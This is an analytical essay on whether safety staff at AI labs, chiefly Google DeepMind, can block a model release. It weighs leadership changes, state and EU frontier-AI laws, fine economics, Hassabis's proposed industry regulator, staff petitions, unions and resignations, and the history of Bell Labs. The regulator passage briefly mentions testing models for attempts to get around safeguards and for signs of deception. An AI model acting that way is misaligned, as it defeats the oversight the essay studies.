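Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works, and that the lab was losing some of its independence. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Some of their colleagues wondered whether Hassabis would eventually leave altogether. These few employees spoke anonymously during a bad year for the lab, but they were in a position to notice whose instructions people followed.

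A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting to California and said Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London. DeepMind may well keep the research autonomy that Google promised, but a lab that chooses its own research topics may still have no power to hold back a model.

Hassabis has kept some of his influence. He and Pichai both told staff that he would advise Kavukcuoglu and the lab's other leaders, and he expected to work closely with Pichai on AGI strategy. With fewer daily duties, he may have more time to argue for caution. But unlike a chief executive, an adviser who is worried about a model cannot order another month of tests. He first has to learn of the problem and then persuade someone else to order them.

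Hassabis may have lost some of his influence over Gemini while he still held the title. He told staff that the models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues, "as they have been for a while". One engineer told Nolan that he had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office, although Google insisted that Hassabis was present and often in London. Outsiders can check a public register to see when a company replaces a board, but they have no comparable way to see when an executive stops taking part in decisions.

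The inside view is most likely to hold if Hassabis's successor, Kavukcuoglu, shares his concerns. Kavukcuoglu has worked at DeepMind for 13 years, and Hassabis wrote that he had championed its mission from the start. He may be just as careful as Hassabis. But he still has to build his own standing with Pichai, and he took over when Google was behind its rivals and a delay would hurt it more than usual. Pichai told staff that the company had "to continue to move fast".

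Two other insiders lost patience with working from within that summer. Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, resigned in June after arguing internally for months, without success, over a Pentagon contract. He had tried to enlist Dean as an ally. Dean left in August, when few people at Google had more seniority or a longer record of success. Nolan reported that Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company let his new team make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest.

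Google has since released Gemini 4, which was still unfinished when Hassabis stepped aside, so there has already been at least one major release decision under the new leadership. In August, neither Pichai nor Hassabis explained whether the change affected who approves a model. The framework published that April refers only to an "appropriate governance function", so Google could reassign that role without revising the framework.

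## The view that only outside authority makes an internal refusal hold

Google can rewrite its own safety framework, and a parent company can likewise change any other protection it gives its lab. On this view, people who object to a product are protected only when overruling them would break a duty the company owes to an outside body, such as a regulator or court.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley came to this conclusion after leaving OpenAI's board. The board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days. As board members, Toner and McCauley had held much the kind of legal power that DeepMind's founders spent years trying to get. In The Economist in May 2024, they wrote that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

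Some lab leaders now want outside control too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for compulsory audits of the most powerful models, similar to the safety checks on aircraft. In a June 2026 essay quoted by Coin Insider, he wrote that the release of models that fall short "should be blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety". Altman and Hassabis also want outsiders to examine models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Outside control also makes commercial sense, because a lab that delays a model on its own may lose customers to its rivals, but it loses far fewer if the rivals have to pass the same test.

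### What the law requires inside a company

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, and the internal governance that ensures it does so. The company must also publish a summary of those assessments by the time it releases the model.

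A company that breaks its own framework therefore breaks state law. If Google's framework required the Launch Review forum to approve every model, Google's managers could not lawfully skip the forum, but they could change the framework first. The law gives a company 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so the public might learn of the change only after the release.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that its duties were too vague, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared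 with 15 days in California. It also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the financial regulator. The statement covers the company's owners and contact details, not the safety of its models, so the requirement is only a little like a licence.

The EU AI Act of 2024 goes further, requiring companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks those models pose. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that fail to do so. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing.

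The Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 and signed by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, sets out how companies can meet these duties. Its safety chapter comes closest to addressing the parent's means of control. Signatories agree to make specific people responsible for overseeing and managing risk, and to give them enough staff, money, information and compute. They also agree to give risk staff enough independence to make unbiased assessments. A parent that gave its safety team too little compute would be breaking a commitment to a regulator, but the company is the first to judge how much is enough.

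None of these laws gives a safety team a veto. Officials can also bind a single company by agreement, as the attorneys general of California and Delaware did with OpenAI in 2025.

### Could Washington cancel the state laws?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that federal rules override some of these laws. But Congress had not passed a law overriding them by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

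At least two proposals in Congress would limit state regulation of AI developers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned in June that a draft bill could override several states' laws on frontier developers. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, proposed in November to let states keep any rules stricter than the federal ones. Democrats take control of the House in January, which may help her version.

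### Which company the law binds

Under the California and New York laws, a developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous year. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares its owner. This keeps a large parent company from avoiding the laws by putting its lab in a small subsidiary. A lab owned by Alphabet, for example, would qualify as large even if it had no sales.

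The duties, however, fall on the company that trained the model. Neither state makes a parent company share them just because its revenue counted towards the threshold. At Alphabet, it isn't obvious which company trained the model, since DeepMind's directors reported that other companies in the group employed its workforce. If a subsidiary trained it, the parent could order its release and leave the subsidiary responsible.

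The EU instead treats a company as the provider if it has someone else develop a model and then markets it under its own brand. Google would therefore be responsible for Gemini even if DeepMind had done all the training. The rule puts the duty on the company that can overrule the lab, but it gives the lab no legal standing of its own.

### Protection for the person who objects

Regulators will rarely learn that a company has broken its framework unless an employee tells them. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee sues and shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must produce "clear and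 convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel and tell their directors every quarter what employees report through it.

These rules protect employees who report a problem, but a member of a launch committee may need protection for refusing to approve a launch. An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law. It should cover a reviewer who will not approve a launch that skips a test required by the published framework. It probably doesn't cover one who refuses because they think the test itself is too weak, although SB 53 might still protect them if they reported the danger.

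SB 53 also sets a high threshold for danger. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An employee worried that a chatbot is harming teenagers one at a time would have to rely on other laws.

The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so New York employees must rely on the state's general labour law. The EU's whistleblower directive now covers reports of AI Act violations. DeepMind's London researchers fall outside it because Britain has left the EU, and California's labour laws may not protect them either. They would mostly depend on British whistleblowing law.

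### What a month's head start is worth

Suppose a company with revenue of $40 billion a year has a new model ready, and its safety staff want another month of testing. Launching now would bring in an extra $200 million but would break the company's published framework. If *p* is the chance of a fine and *F* is its size, the expected fine is *p* × *F*. On money alone, the company should wait only if that is more than $200 million, so the break-even probability is $200 million divided by *F*.

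For comparison, the table includes the proposed FRONTIER Act, which would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

| Law | Maximum fine | Chance of a fine that makes waiting cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | None; the gain is 200 times the fine |
| New York, from January 2027 | $3 million for a repeat violation | None; the gain is 67 times the fine |
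| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | $30 million for one violation lasting 30 days | None; the gain is nearly 7 times the fine |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or $1.2 billion | About 17 percent |

Only the EU's fine is large enough to change the decision. If the Commission fined the company a quarter of the maximum, the break-even chance would rise to 67 percent. The real figures would be somewhat lower, because the company would not keep all of the extra revenue as profit.

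A rich parent can make a lab's legal duties more effective because it raises the maximum fine. Alphabet's revenue was about $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $12 billion, and a 2 percent chance of paying that would outweigh the $200 million. An independent lab with $5 billion in revenue would face at most $150 million, and could gain more than it paid even if the fine were certain. But the Act bases the fine on the provider's revenue, so a group would have reason to argue that the provider was one of its smaller companies.

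The calculation also leaves out lawsuits, bad publicity and the cost of withdrawing a model from Europe. More importantly, it applies only if an early launch breaks a rule. If the framework lets the chief executive accept the risk, overruling the safety staff may be legal, in which case the expected fine is zero.

### Hassabis's proposal for an industry regulator

In July 2026, a few weeks before he stepped down as chief executive, Hassabis called for an outside body to test frontier models. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes FINRA as a private, industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street under government oversight. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that AI companies provide most of the new body's funding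 and that independent technical experts and open-source developers sit on its board.

The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. Labs would submit them up to 30 days before release, and the body would test for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, attempts to get around safeguards, and signs of deception. Submission would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before being deployed in the US. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs.

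In the voluntary stage, the body could only advise, so Google could still release a model that did badly in testing. In the compulsory stage, the body would have a veto over American releases that neither Hassabis nor Pichai could override. A lab's own safety staff would gain no formal power, but managers would have more reason to listen to a warning that a model was likely to fail. Hassabis's proposal doesn't cover who inside a company should decide whether to release a model, or what should happen if a model passes the outside tests but the lab's own staff still think it is unsafe.

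Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running by the end of the year. Three days after he published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Officials circulated a draft executive order, but The Information reported that the effort had lost momentum (*Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). At the end of September, the White House announced a different order and an accord with the industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*), and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

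The administration has sometimes been stricter in practice. Axios reported that officials, fearing cyberattacks, resorted to "improvised regulation" twice in the summer of 2026, first over models from Anthropic and then over models from OpenAI. Such pressure can delay a release, but a safety team cannot count on it.

### Can outsiders do the job?

Regulators may understand a new model less well than the people who built it. Hassabis proposes that the body pay enough to attract good scientists and develop its first tests with the labs' help before building secret tests of its own. Until then, the labs would help design the tests used on their own models.

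Aviation, Amodei's model for AI, shows that employees who hold a regulator's authority can still face pressure within their company. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees approve parts of new aircraft on its behalf, but Boeing still paid and managed them. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, a House committee investigated and in 2020 described an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the employees who answered, 39 percent perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

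Industry funding can lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The risk depends largely on whether those companies can stop paying. New York will charge large developers for its new office, but the state sets each company's share and can penalise those that don't pay. A self-regulator that relied on voluntary contributions would be in a weaker position, rather like a lab that has to ask its parent company for a budget every year.

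Companies and their allies can also press for weaker laws. New York cut its maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. Colorado replaced its broader AI law in May 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued but before any court had ruled. Legal duties are therefore not permanent, though a parent company can't repeal them quickly and on its own, as it can its own policies.

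Another danger is that companies produce paperwork instead of judgement. When the law punishes a company for breaking its own framework, its lawyers have good reason to keep the framework vague. It would be hard to break a rule like Google's, which leaves approval to an unnamed "appropriate governance function".

The FRONTIER Act tries to address this by requiring the largest developers to hire government-licensed verifiers, who would see unredacted material and judge whether a company's framework and governance reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. A verifier could criticise a framework even if the company had followed it fully. But the developer would be the verifier's client, so a verifier that was too strict might lose the work.

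## The view that scarce staff hold the power to refuse

Google could replace DeepMind's directors within about a month, but it would need much longer to replace the researchers who know how to build Gemini. People who think scarce staff hold the power to refuse believe this difference matters more than anything in a lab's charter. Much of a lab's value is its researchers' knowledge, which they can take to a competitor. A parent company will therefore heed their objections to a product when it would lose more money from their leaving than it would earn from the product.

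That cost can be very high. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), Google paid more than $2 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer and part of his team from the start-up Character.AI. Shazeer, who had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, left for OpenAI in June 2026.

Researchers who threaten to leave do not have a veto, because the company can always go ahead and let them leave. Staff at Google and OpenAI have tested their power at least four times. Three of these disputes were mainly about military work rather than a product's technical safety, but they still show when staff can make a company give up something it wants.

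| Dispute | What staff wanted | How many took part | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | An end to work on AI for military drone footage | About 4,000 signed a petition | Let the contract lapse |
| Altman's dismissal, OpenAI, 2023 | His return and the board's resignation | More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter | Reinstated him and replaced most of the board |
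| Pentagon agreement, Google, 2026 | No classified military work | More than 580 signed a letter | Signed the agreement |
| Union bid, DeepMind London, since May 2026 | A right to refuse work and an independent ethics body | The union would represent 1,000 to 1,200 staff | Declined to recognise the unions voluntarily |

### Why Google gave way in 2018 but not in 2026

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help choose targets. A petition against it drew roughly 4,000 signatures, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, and had the support of about one Google employee in twenty. Several people resigned. Google's leaders resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Google also published a pledge not to build AI for weapons,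 which it dropped in 2025.

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Under the agreement, the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Google also accepted that it could not veto particular uses, and agreed to adjust its safety filters if the government asked. Google therefore gave up much of its power to refuse before anyone at DeepMind could know how the Pentagon would use the models.

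Hundreds of employees had signed a letter asking Pichai to turn the deal down. The number later reached about 1,000, according to one DeepMind researcher, but that was only about one in 200 Alphabet employees. Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers' position since 2018. She said Google had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Some staff did not know about the letter.

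Refusing had also become riskier for Google. Anthropic had rejected similar terms, and the Pentagon responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk" and ordering the military and its contractors to stop using its products. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon all accepted such terms, so a researcher who left Google over the deal could find few large AI companies that had refused them.

OpenAI's staff may have had more effect. The company's own Pentagon deal led to dissent among employees, a customer boycott of ChatGPT and the resignation of Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of its robotics team (Michigan Public, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*, 2026). Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. But customers were leaving too, so it is hard to know how much of this was due to the staff.

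### Alex Turner's plan

Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher who resigned in June 2026, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) that he had expected a mass protest to fail. He thought Google would not care if 100 research engineers quit, because AI teams depend on a few people who are hard to replace. He thought ten of those people, or even one, might be enough.

He had in mind Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner gathered about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to act, and found several senior employees who indicated they would back Dean if he confronted Pichai. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, as did 18 DeepMind employees, eight of them at Turner's urging. The New York Times reported that the signatures made some officials more wary of relying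 on Google, since they remembered it had backed out of Maven.

Turner then wrote a 25-page counter-proposal so that Dean would have something specific to ask for. It included contract language that ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and untargeted profiling of people, but allowed uses such as missile defence. Under the proposal, the chief scientist would appoint a seven-member review body to advise on contracts, with two seats for Google's cloud business. The body could delay a deal by at most ten days. Google's leaders could overrule it, but they would have to disclose this in a yearly report to the company's AI staff.

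He presented the idea to Dean over lunch in March, but Dean did not take up his suggestion that he lead the review body. In April, Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Turner never got their assessment, and Google signed the Pentagon deal later that month.

Turner thinks Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave, and infers from the weak contract that Dean never made that threat. This is a guess, since Dean may have objected in private. Dean left in August, apparently on good terms, according to The Week's *Google*. Turner acknowledges that nothing public links the departure to the Pentagon. His theory that one irreplaceable person could change Google's decision therefore remains untested.

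### How OpenAI's staff defeated its board

Staff won their clearest victory at OpenAI, over its board. On 17 November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do so because the non-profit board controlled the company and answered to no shareholders.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered Altman a job and said it had places for his colleagues too. More than 700 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted to dismiss Altman. Altman was back within five days of his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

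The threat worked because almost everyone joined in and Microsoft had the money and computing power to employ them. The employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because his dismissal put at risk a planned sale of some of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Nobody can say how many signed out of loyalty, self-interest or pressure from colleagues.

The board had not been trying to stop a particular product, and it explained its decision badly. A board with a better case might have kept more of its staff. Even so, employees who own shares stand to lose money whenever a board holds back a profitable release, which gives them a reason to side with the managers who want to sell it. An independent DeepMind might have faced the same problem, because Google could have offered jobs to researchers who disliked the new board's decisions.

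### The union bid in London

DeepMind's London staff are seeking power they can use without leaving. In May 2026 two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, asked Google to recognise them as the staff's representatives. The Pentagon deal was the final straw for the organisers, but Nolan traces the campaign back to the loss of the weapons pledge.

According to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*, workers want a right to refuse projects on moral grounds and an independent body to oversee ethics. The union reported 98 percent support in a vote employees organised themselves. Google told Fortune (2026) there had been "no vote to unionize".

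Google rejected the request on 19 May but offered talks through ACAS, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. The two sides could not agree, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order a ballot that would bind the company. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED, quotes a CWU officer accusing management of "box-ticking". Google replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides.

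Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that, as of 1 December, organisers expected a vote soon, which they would win if more people voted yes than no. Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google has let a different union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices under a new law on workplace access. If Prospect attracts many of the staff, this could divide them.

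Winning the ballot would not secure the ethics demands. In its *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, Unite the Union asks for bargaining over "Pay, Hours & Holidays", and DeepMind's management argues that bargaining must be limited to those subjects. Google could therefore decline to discuss its work with the Pentagon. The union could threaten to strike, but British law protects strikes over matters such as pay, conditions and duties, so a strike for the right to refuse work would probably be on firmer legal ground than one against a military contract.

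If staff won a right to refuse, a researcher could stay off a project without losing their job. But Google could still give the work to someone else, so the right would stop a product only if nearly everyone with the necessary skills used it. An ethics body might do more, but only if Google couldn't overrule it or choose its members.

### What makes a threat to leave work

Researchers who threaten to quit need somewhere to go, and in 2026 the best of them had plenty of offers. The week Shazeer left, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold, joined Anthropic. But people who are leaving anyway have little to bargain with, since the company can't keep them by dropping a product. DeepMind employees told Nolan that many colleagues were moving to labs that had not yet gone public, hoping to get rich when those labs did.

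Unvested shares weaken the power of scarce staff to refuse. Technology companies often pay part of an employee's salary in shares that they hand over gradually, over several years, and anyone who leaves early loses the rest. Google has also given some DeepMind staff large bonuses to stay.

Bonuses can break up a group as well as keep an individual. Turner imagines Google offering $15 million each to the senior members of a group that has threatened to quit. Paying ten people would cost $150 million, less than a tenth of the Shazeer deal, and Google might not need to pay them all. Once a few accepted, the others would doubt the threat could succeed and would have less reason to give up their jobs. This is partly why Turner placed his hopes in one person.

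Employment contracts can make it harder to leave or to speak out. English courts may enforce a reasonable ban on joining a competitor, so a researcher in London may have to wait months before starting at a rival lab. California law makes nearly all such bans void. DeepMind's contracts barred staff for life from criticising the company. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts, defied this ban. Within weeks, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce it against former employees, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026).

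Staff who protest without resigning may also lose their jobs. An engineer who handed out leaflets in DeepMind's London offices about Google's work for the Israeli government later brought a claim for unfair dismissal (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal*). He says Google wrongly treated him as having resigned, and Google disputes his account.

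Researchers may also become less scarce. Organisers told Steinhorn that they wanted a union now, before companies could claim that AI could replace them. AI already writes most of the code at the leading labs, so a threat to stop work may become less effective each year, even if the people who direct the coding remain hard to replace.

### The lab that objectors leave behind

A resignation can draw attention to a problem, but it removes someone who was trying to fix it. Liguori had helped with the union campaign but will have no vote in the ballot. Turner took with him more than two years' experience on DeepMind's safety team and his contacts among sympathetic colleagues.

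In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described how, if the people who care most about an organisation's faults leave first, those who remain will complain less. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 researchers oppose a release and 20 of them quit. The objectors' share falls from 30 percent to 12.5 percent, and managers could then truthfully say that most staff support the release.

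More objectors have left since the spring. TechRadar's *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* reports that René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security at Google, resigned over the Pentagon deal. In October the BBC spoke to several people who had recently left DeepMind or were planning to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). If some of them join a more cautious lab, that lab gains their skills and their votes. Google still has its Pentagon agreement, and fewer of its remaining employees are likely to object to the next one.

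## Does secure funding leave a lab free to refuse?

A researcher who objects to a product has less reason to resign if the lab can hold it back without risking its budget. Few, if any, industrial labs have had a more dependable income than Bell Labs. AT&T's customers paid for it through their telephone bills, and most couldn't switch to another telephone company. If secure funding were enough to let a lab refuse its parent company, Bell Labs should have been able to.

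### How telephone bills paid for Bell Labs

AT&T and its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, jointly owned Bell Labs. AT&T also owned most of the local telephone companies, and the whole group was called the Bell System.

The local companies paid AT&T a percentage of their revenue each year for research and other central services, about 1 percent for much of the postwar period. AT&T used part of this money to pay the Labs' researchers and the engineers who planned the network, as Thompson explains in *Bell Labs*. Western Electric paid the Labs' staff who developed the products it manufactured, and recovered the cost in the prices it charged the telephone companies.

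Regulators let the telephone companies pass these costs on to customers. State commissions set prices high enough to cover a company's approved costs and give it a fair return on its investment. The fee to AT&T was one of those costs, and equipment from Western Electric was part of the investment. A commission could question the payments, and in 1930 the Supreme Court required closer scrutiny of them in *Smith v. Illinois Bell*, but a telephone company could normally expect to recover what it paid for research.

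The cost to each customer was small. In *Memories*, his account of working at the Labs in the 1960s, Noll (2015) reports that the Bell System spent about 2.8 percent of its revenue on research and development, and only 0.3 percent on research alone. A customer with a $10 bill paid 28 cents for research and development, of which about 3 cents went to research. The Bell System took in roughly $11 billion in 1965, so the share for research came to more than $30 million a year.

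Research took about 12 percent of the Labs' budget, and the formal research department employed about 6 percent of the staff. Most of the 14,000 people who worked there in 1965 were developing products or systems, largely at Western Electric's expense. Even the researchers were protected only from the market, not from AT&T, which still chose the Labs' leaders and decided how much of the telephone companies' money to pass on.

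An antitrust case broke up the Bell System on 1 January 1984. AT&T kept Western Electric and most of Bell Labs. The local companies became seven independent regional ones, which now sent their research money to a shared research company, Bellcore. That left Western Electric to support Bell Labs, and Thompson writes that the Labs' work gradually became more product-oriented.

The work began to change while there was still plenty of money. A few years after the break-up, Noll studied its effects for the National Science Foundation and found that the successor labs' combined funding and staff numbers had held up well, though he was worried about the future. The timing suggests that a lab's freedom depends on who pays for it as well as how much.

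### The recorder that AT&T shelved

Noll credits the telephone monopoly with giving Bell Labs the freedom to pursue long-term research, but that freedom had limits even when the money was most secure. In the early 1930s Clarence Hickman, an engineer at the Labs, built a machine that recorded telephone messages on magnetic tape, much like later answering machines. AT&T did not sell it. Its managers feared that people would use the telephone less, especially for business or private matters, if they knew the other person could record them.

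The historian Mark Clark found Hickman's notebook in the company archives and told the story in *Suppressing Innovation* (1993). Gizmodo reports that AT&T ordered the Labs to stop all research into magnetic storage. The article quotes Clark making a narrower claim, that AT&T "refused to develop magnetic recording for consumer use" and discouraged others from developing it. On either account, the Labs' dependable income did not enable Hickman to get his invention to the public. His own managers did not take his side either, since Clark holds the leaders of both the Labs and AT&T responsible for hiding the work.

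The recorder case is the reverse of a safety refusal, because the parent stopped work that a researcher wanted to continue, but it shows that the parent decided what left the lab. AT&T's worry about privacy was reasonable, though the company was also protecting its income from calls. As a monopoly, it could act on that worry without losing customers to a rival telephone company that offered a recorder. The arrangement that paid for long-term research also let AT&T keep the results off the market with little financial loss.

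### What the quality staff could stop

Bell Labs also employed people to find faults in Western Electric's products. Walter Shewhart, who devised the control chart for spotting when a manufacturing process has gone wrong, moved to the Labs when it opened in 1925. His colleagues Harold Dodge and Harry Romig worked out how to judge a large batch of parts by testing a few of them.

Under one simple plan of this kind, inspectors test 50 parts and accept the batch only if none is faulty. If 5 percent of the parts are bad, the chance that all 50 pass is 0.95 to the 50th power, or about 8 percent, so the batch will fail about 92 times in 100. Under Dodge and Romig's method, inspectors then checked every part in a failed batch, replaced the bad ones and released the batch. The test could delay a batch without anyone having to confront a manager, but it did not stop the product.

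The Labs' quality assurance staff also audited Western Electric's finished products. They set the standards, rated the products against them and reported poor results to managers in both companies. Their ratings were more like advice than a veto. A bad rating could embarrass a factory's managers and lead to repairs or a design change, but there is no well-known case of the staff permanently blocking a product that Western Electric was determined to ship.

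The Bell System's quality staff may seldom have needed to refuse a product, because the group already had a financial reason to want reliable telephones. Its telephone companies owned the phones in their customers' homes and had to repair them, so a bad batch cost the Bell System money for years. Noll remembers Western Electric's telephones as rarely breaking. A safety team at an AI company has a harder job when the people most likely to be harmed, such as the victims of a cyberattack, are not the company's customers.

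### DeepMind's only customer

DeepMind's income also comes from other companies in its group, but no regulator lets Google recover the cost of funding the lab from captive customers. The accounts of DeepMind Technologies, the original British company, show how its dependence on Google changed.

| Year | Revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54 million | £302 million loss |
| 2018 | £103 million | £470 million loss |
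| 2019 | £266 million | £477 million loss |
| 2020 | £826 million | £44 million profit |
| 2022 | £1,081 million | £61 million profit |
| 2023 | £1,527 million | £113 million profit |
| 2024 | £1,325 million | £174 million profit |

*Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* (Lanxon, 2019) is the source of the figures for 2017 and 2018. Lanxon's figure for the 2017 loss is higher than Hodson's £282 million, perhaps because one of the figures is before tax.

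While DeepMind was losing money, Google kept it going with loans. DeepMind owed its parent £883 million at the end of 2018. According to Bloomberg's *Google’s DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020), the loan grew to £1.1 billion before Google's Irish unit waived both the debt and the interest. Google could then no longer demand its money back, but DeepMind could not have repaid that much from its own income anyway.

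DeepMind made its first profit in 2020, when it sold only to Google companies, according to ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 show that it still had no outside customers in either year.

DeepMind's profit depends on what Google companies agree to pay one another, so it does not make the lab more independent. Its fees include a margin. In 2023 its revenue was about 10 percent higher than its administrative expenses, and in 2024 about 19 percent higher, although revenue had fallen. In 2023 DeepMind also paid its parent a dividend of £175 million, more than its profit that year.

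Most of the lab's costs are also internal charges, because the Alphabet companies that employ its researchers bill it for them. In 2024, staff and related costs were £1,012 million, 91 percent of its administrative expenses. At the end of that year, other Alphabet companies owed it £459 million, two-thirds of its total assets.

DeepMind's equipment would not have helped it operate independently. Its furniture and fittings had a book value of £176,000, and by then it had written off all of the £709,000 it had spent on information technology. A lab in that position can have a respectable sum on paper and still have no machine for training or testing a large model.

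Google LLC, which sits between DeepMind and Alphabet in the ownership chain, has promised in writing to support DeepMind for at least twelve months from the date the directors approve the accounts. The promise is meant to let DeepMind pay its creditors, not to guarantee its budget, so Google could close a research programme at any time without breaking it.

The 13 percent fall in revenue in 2024 is weak evidence that Google was restricting the lab's funding. Google DeepMind is larger than this one British company, and the company's staff costs rose by 22 percent that year. The fall came from a drop in other expenses, from about £564 million to £102 million, which the directors explain only as a reduction in charges from the group. The accounts for 2025, due at Companies House by 30 September 2026, would show whether revenue kept falling, but not how much computing power the lab received.

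### Chips as a budget

For an AI lab, chips can matter more than money. Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes researchers competing for TPUs with Google's search engine and the cloud unit's paying customers. Sundar Pichai admitted that the company was short of computing power in the near term.

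Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, noticed that Gemini could not tell from photographs who was winning a board game. He wanted to work on the problem but concluded he would never get enough chips at Google, so he left to found a company. Dai also recalled that a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months. Some people gave up their projects altogether.

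Before its merger with DeepMind, Google Brain gave each researcher credits to buy time on chips, at a price that rose and fell with demand. A system like this could give a safety team its own budget, but the budget would buy less when the team most needed it. If the price doubled while everyone was rushing to finish a new model, the same credits would buy half as many tests. A guaranteed number of hours on a set number of chips would be more useful to the team than a fixed sum in credits or pounds.

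Managers can also use chips to influence what people do. Google offered Anna Goldie more computing power when she was about to leave DeepMind to found a company. Tom McGrath, who left in 2023, said that researchers who worked on the main language models got chips and promotions, while others might get no chips at all. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google tends to reorganise projects that are doing badly and reallocate their computing power.

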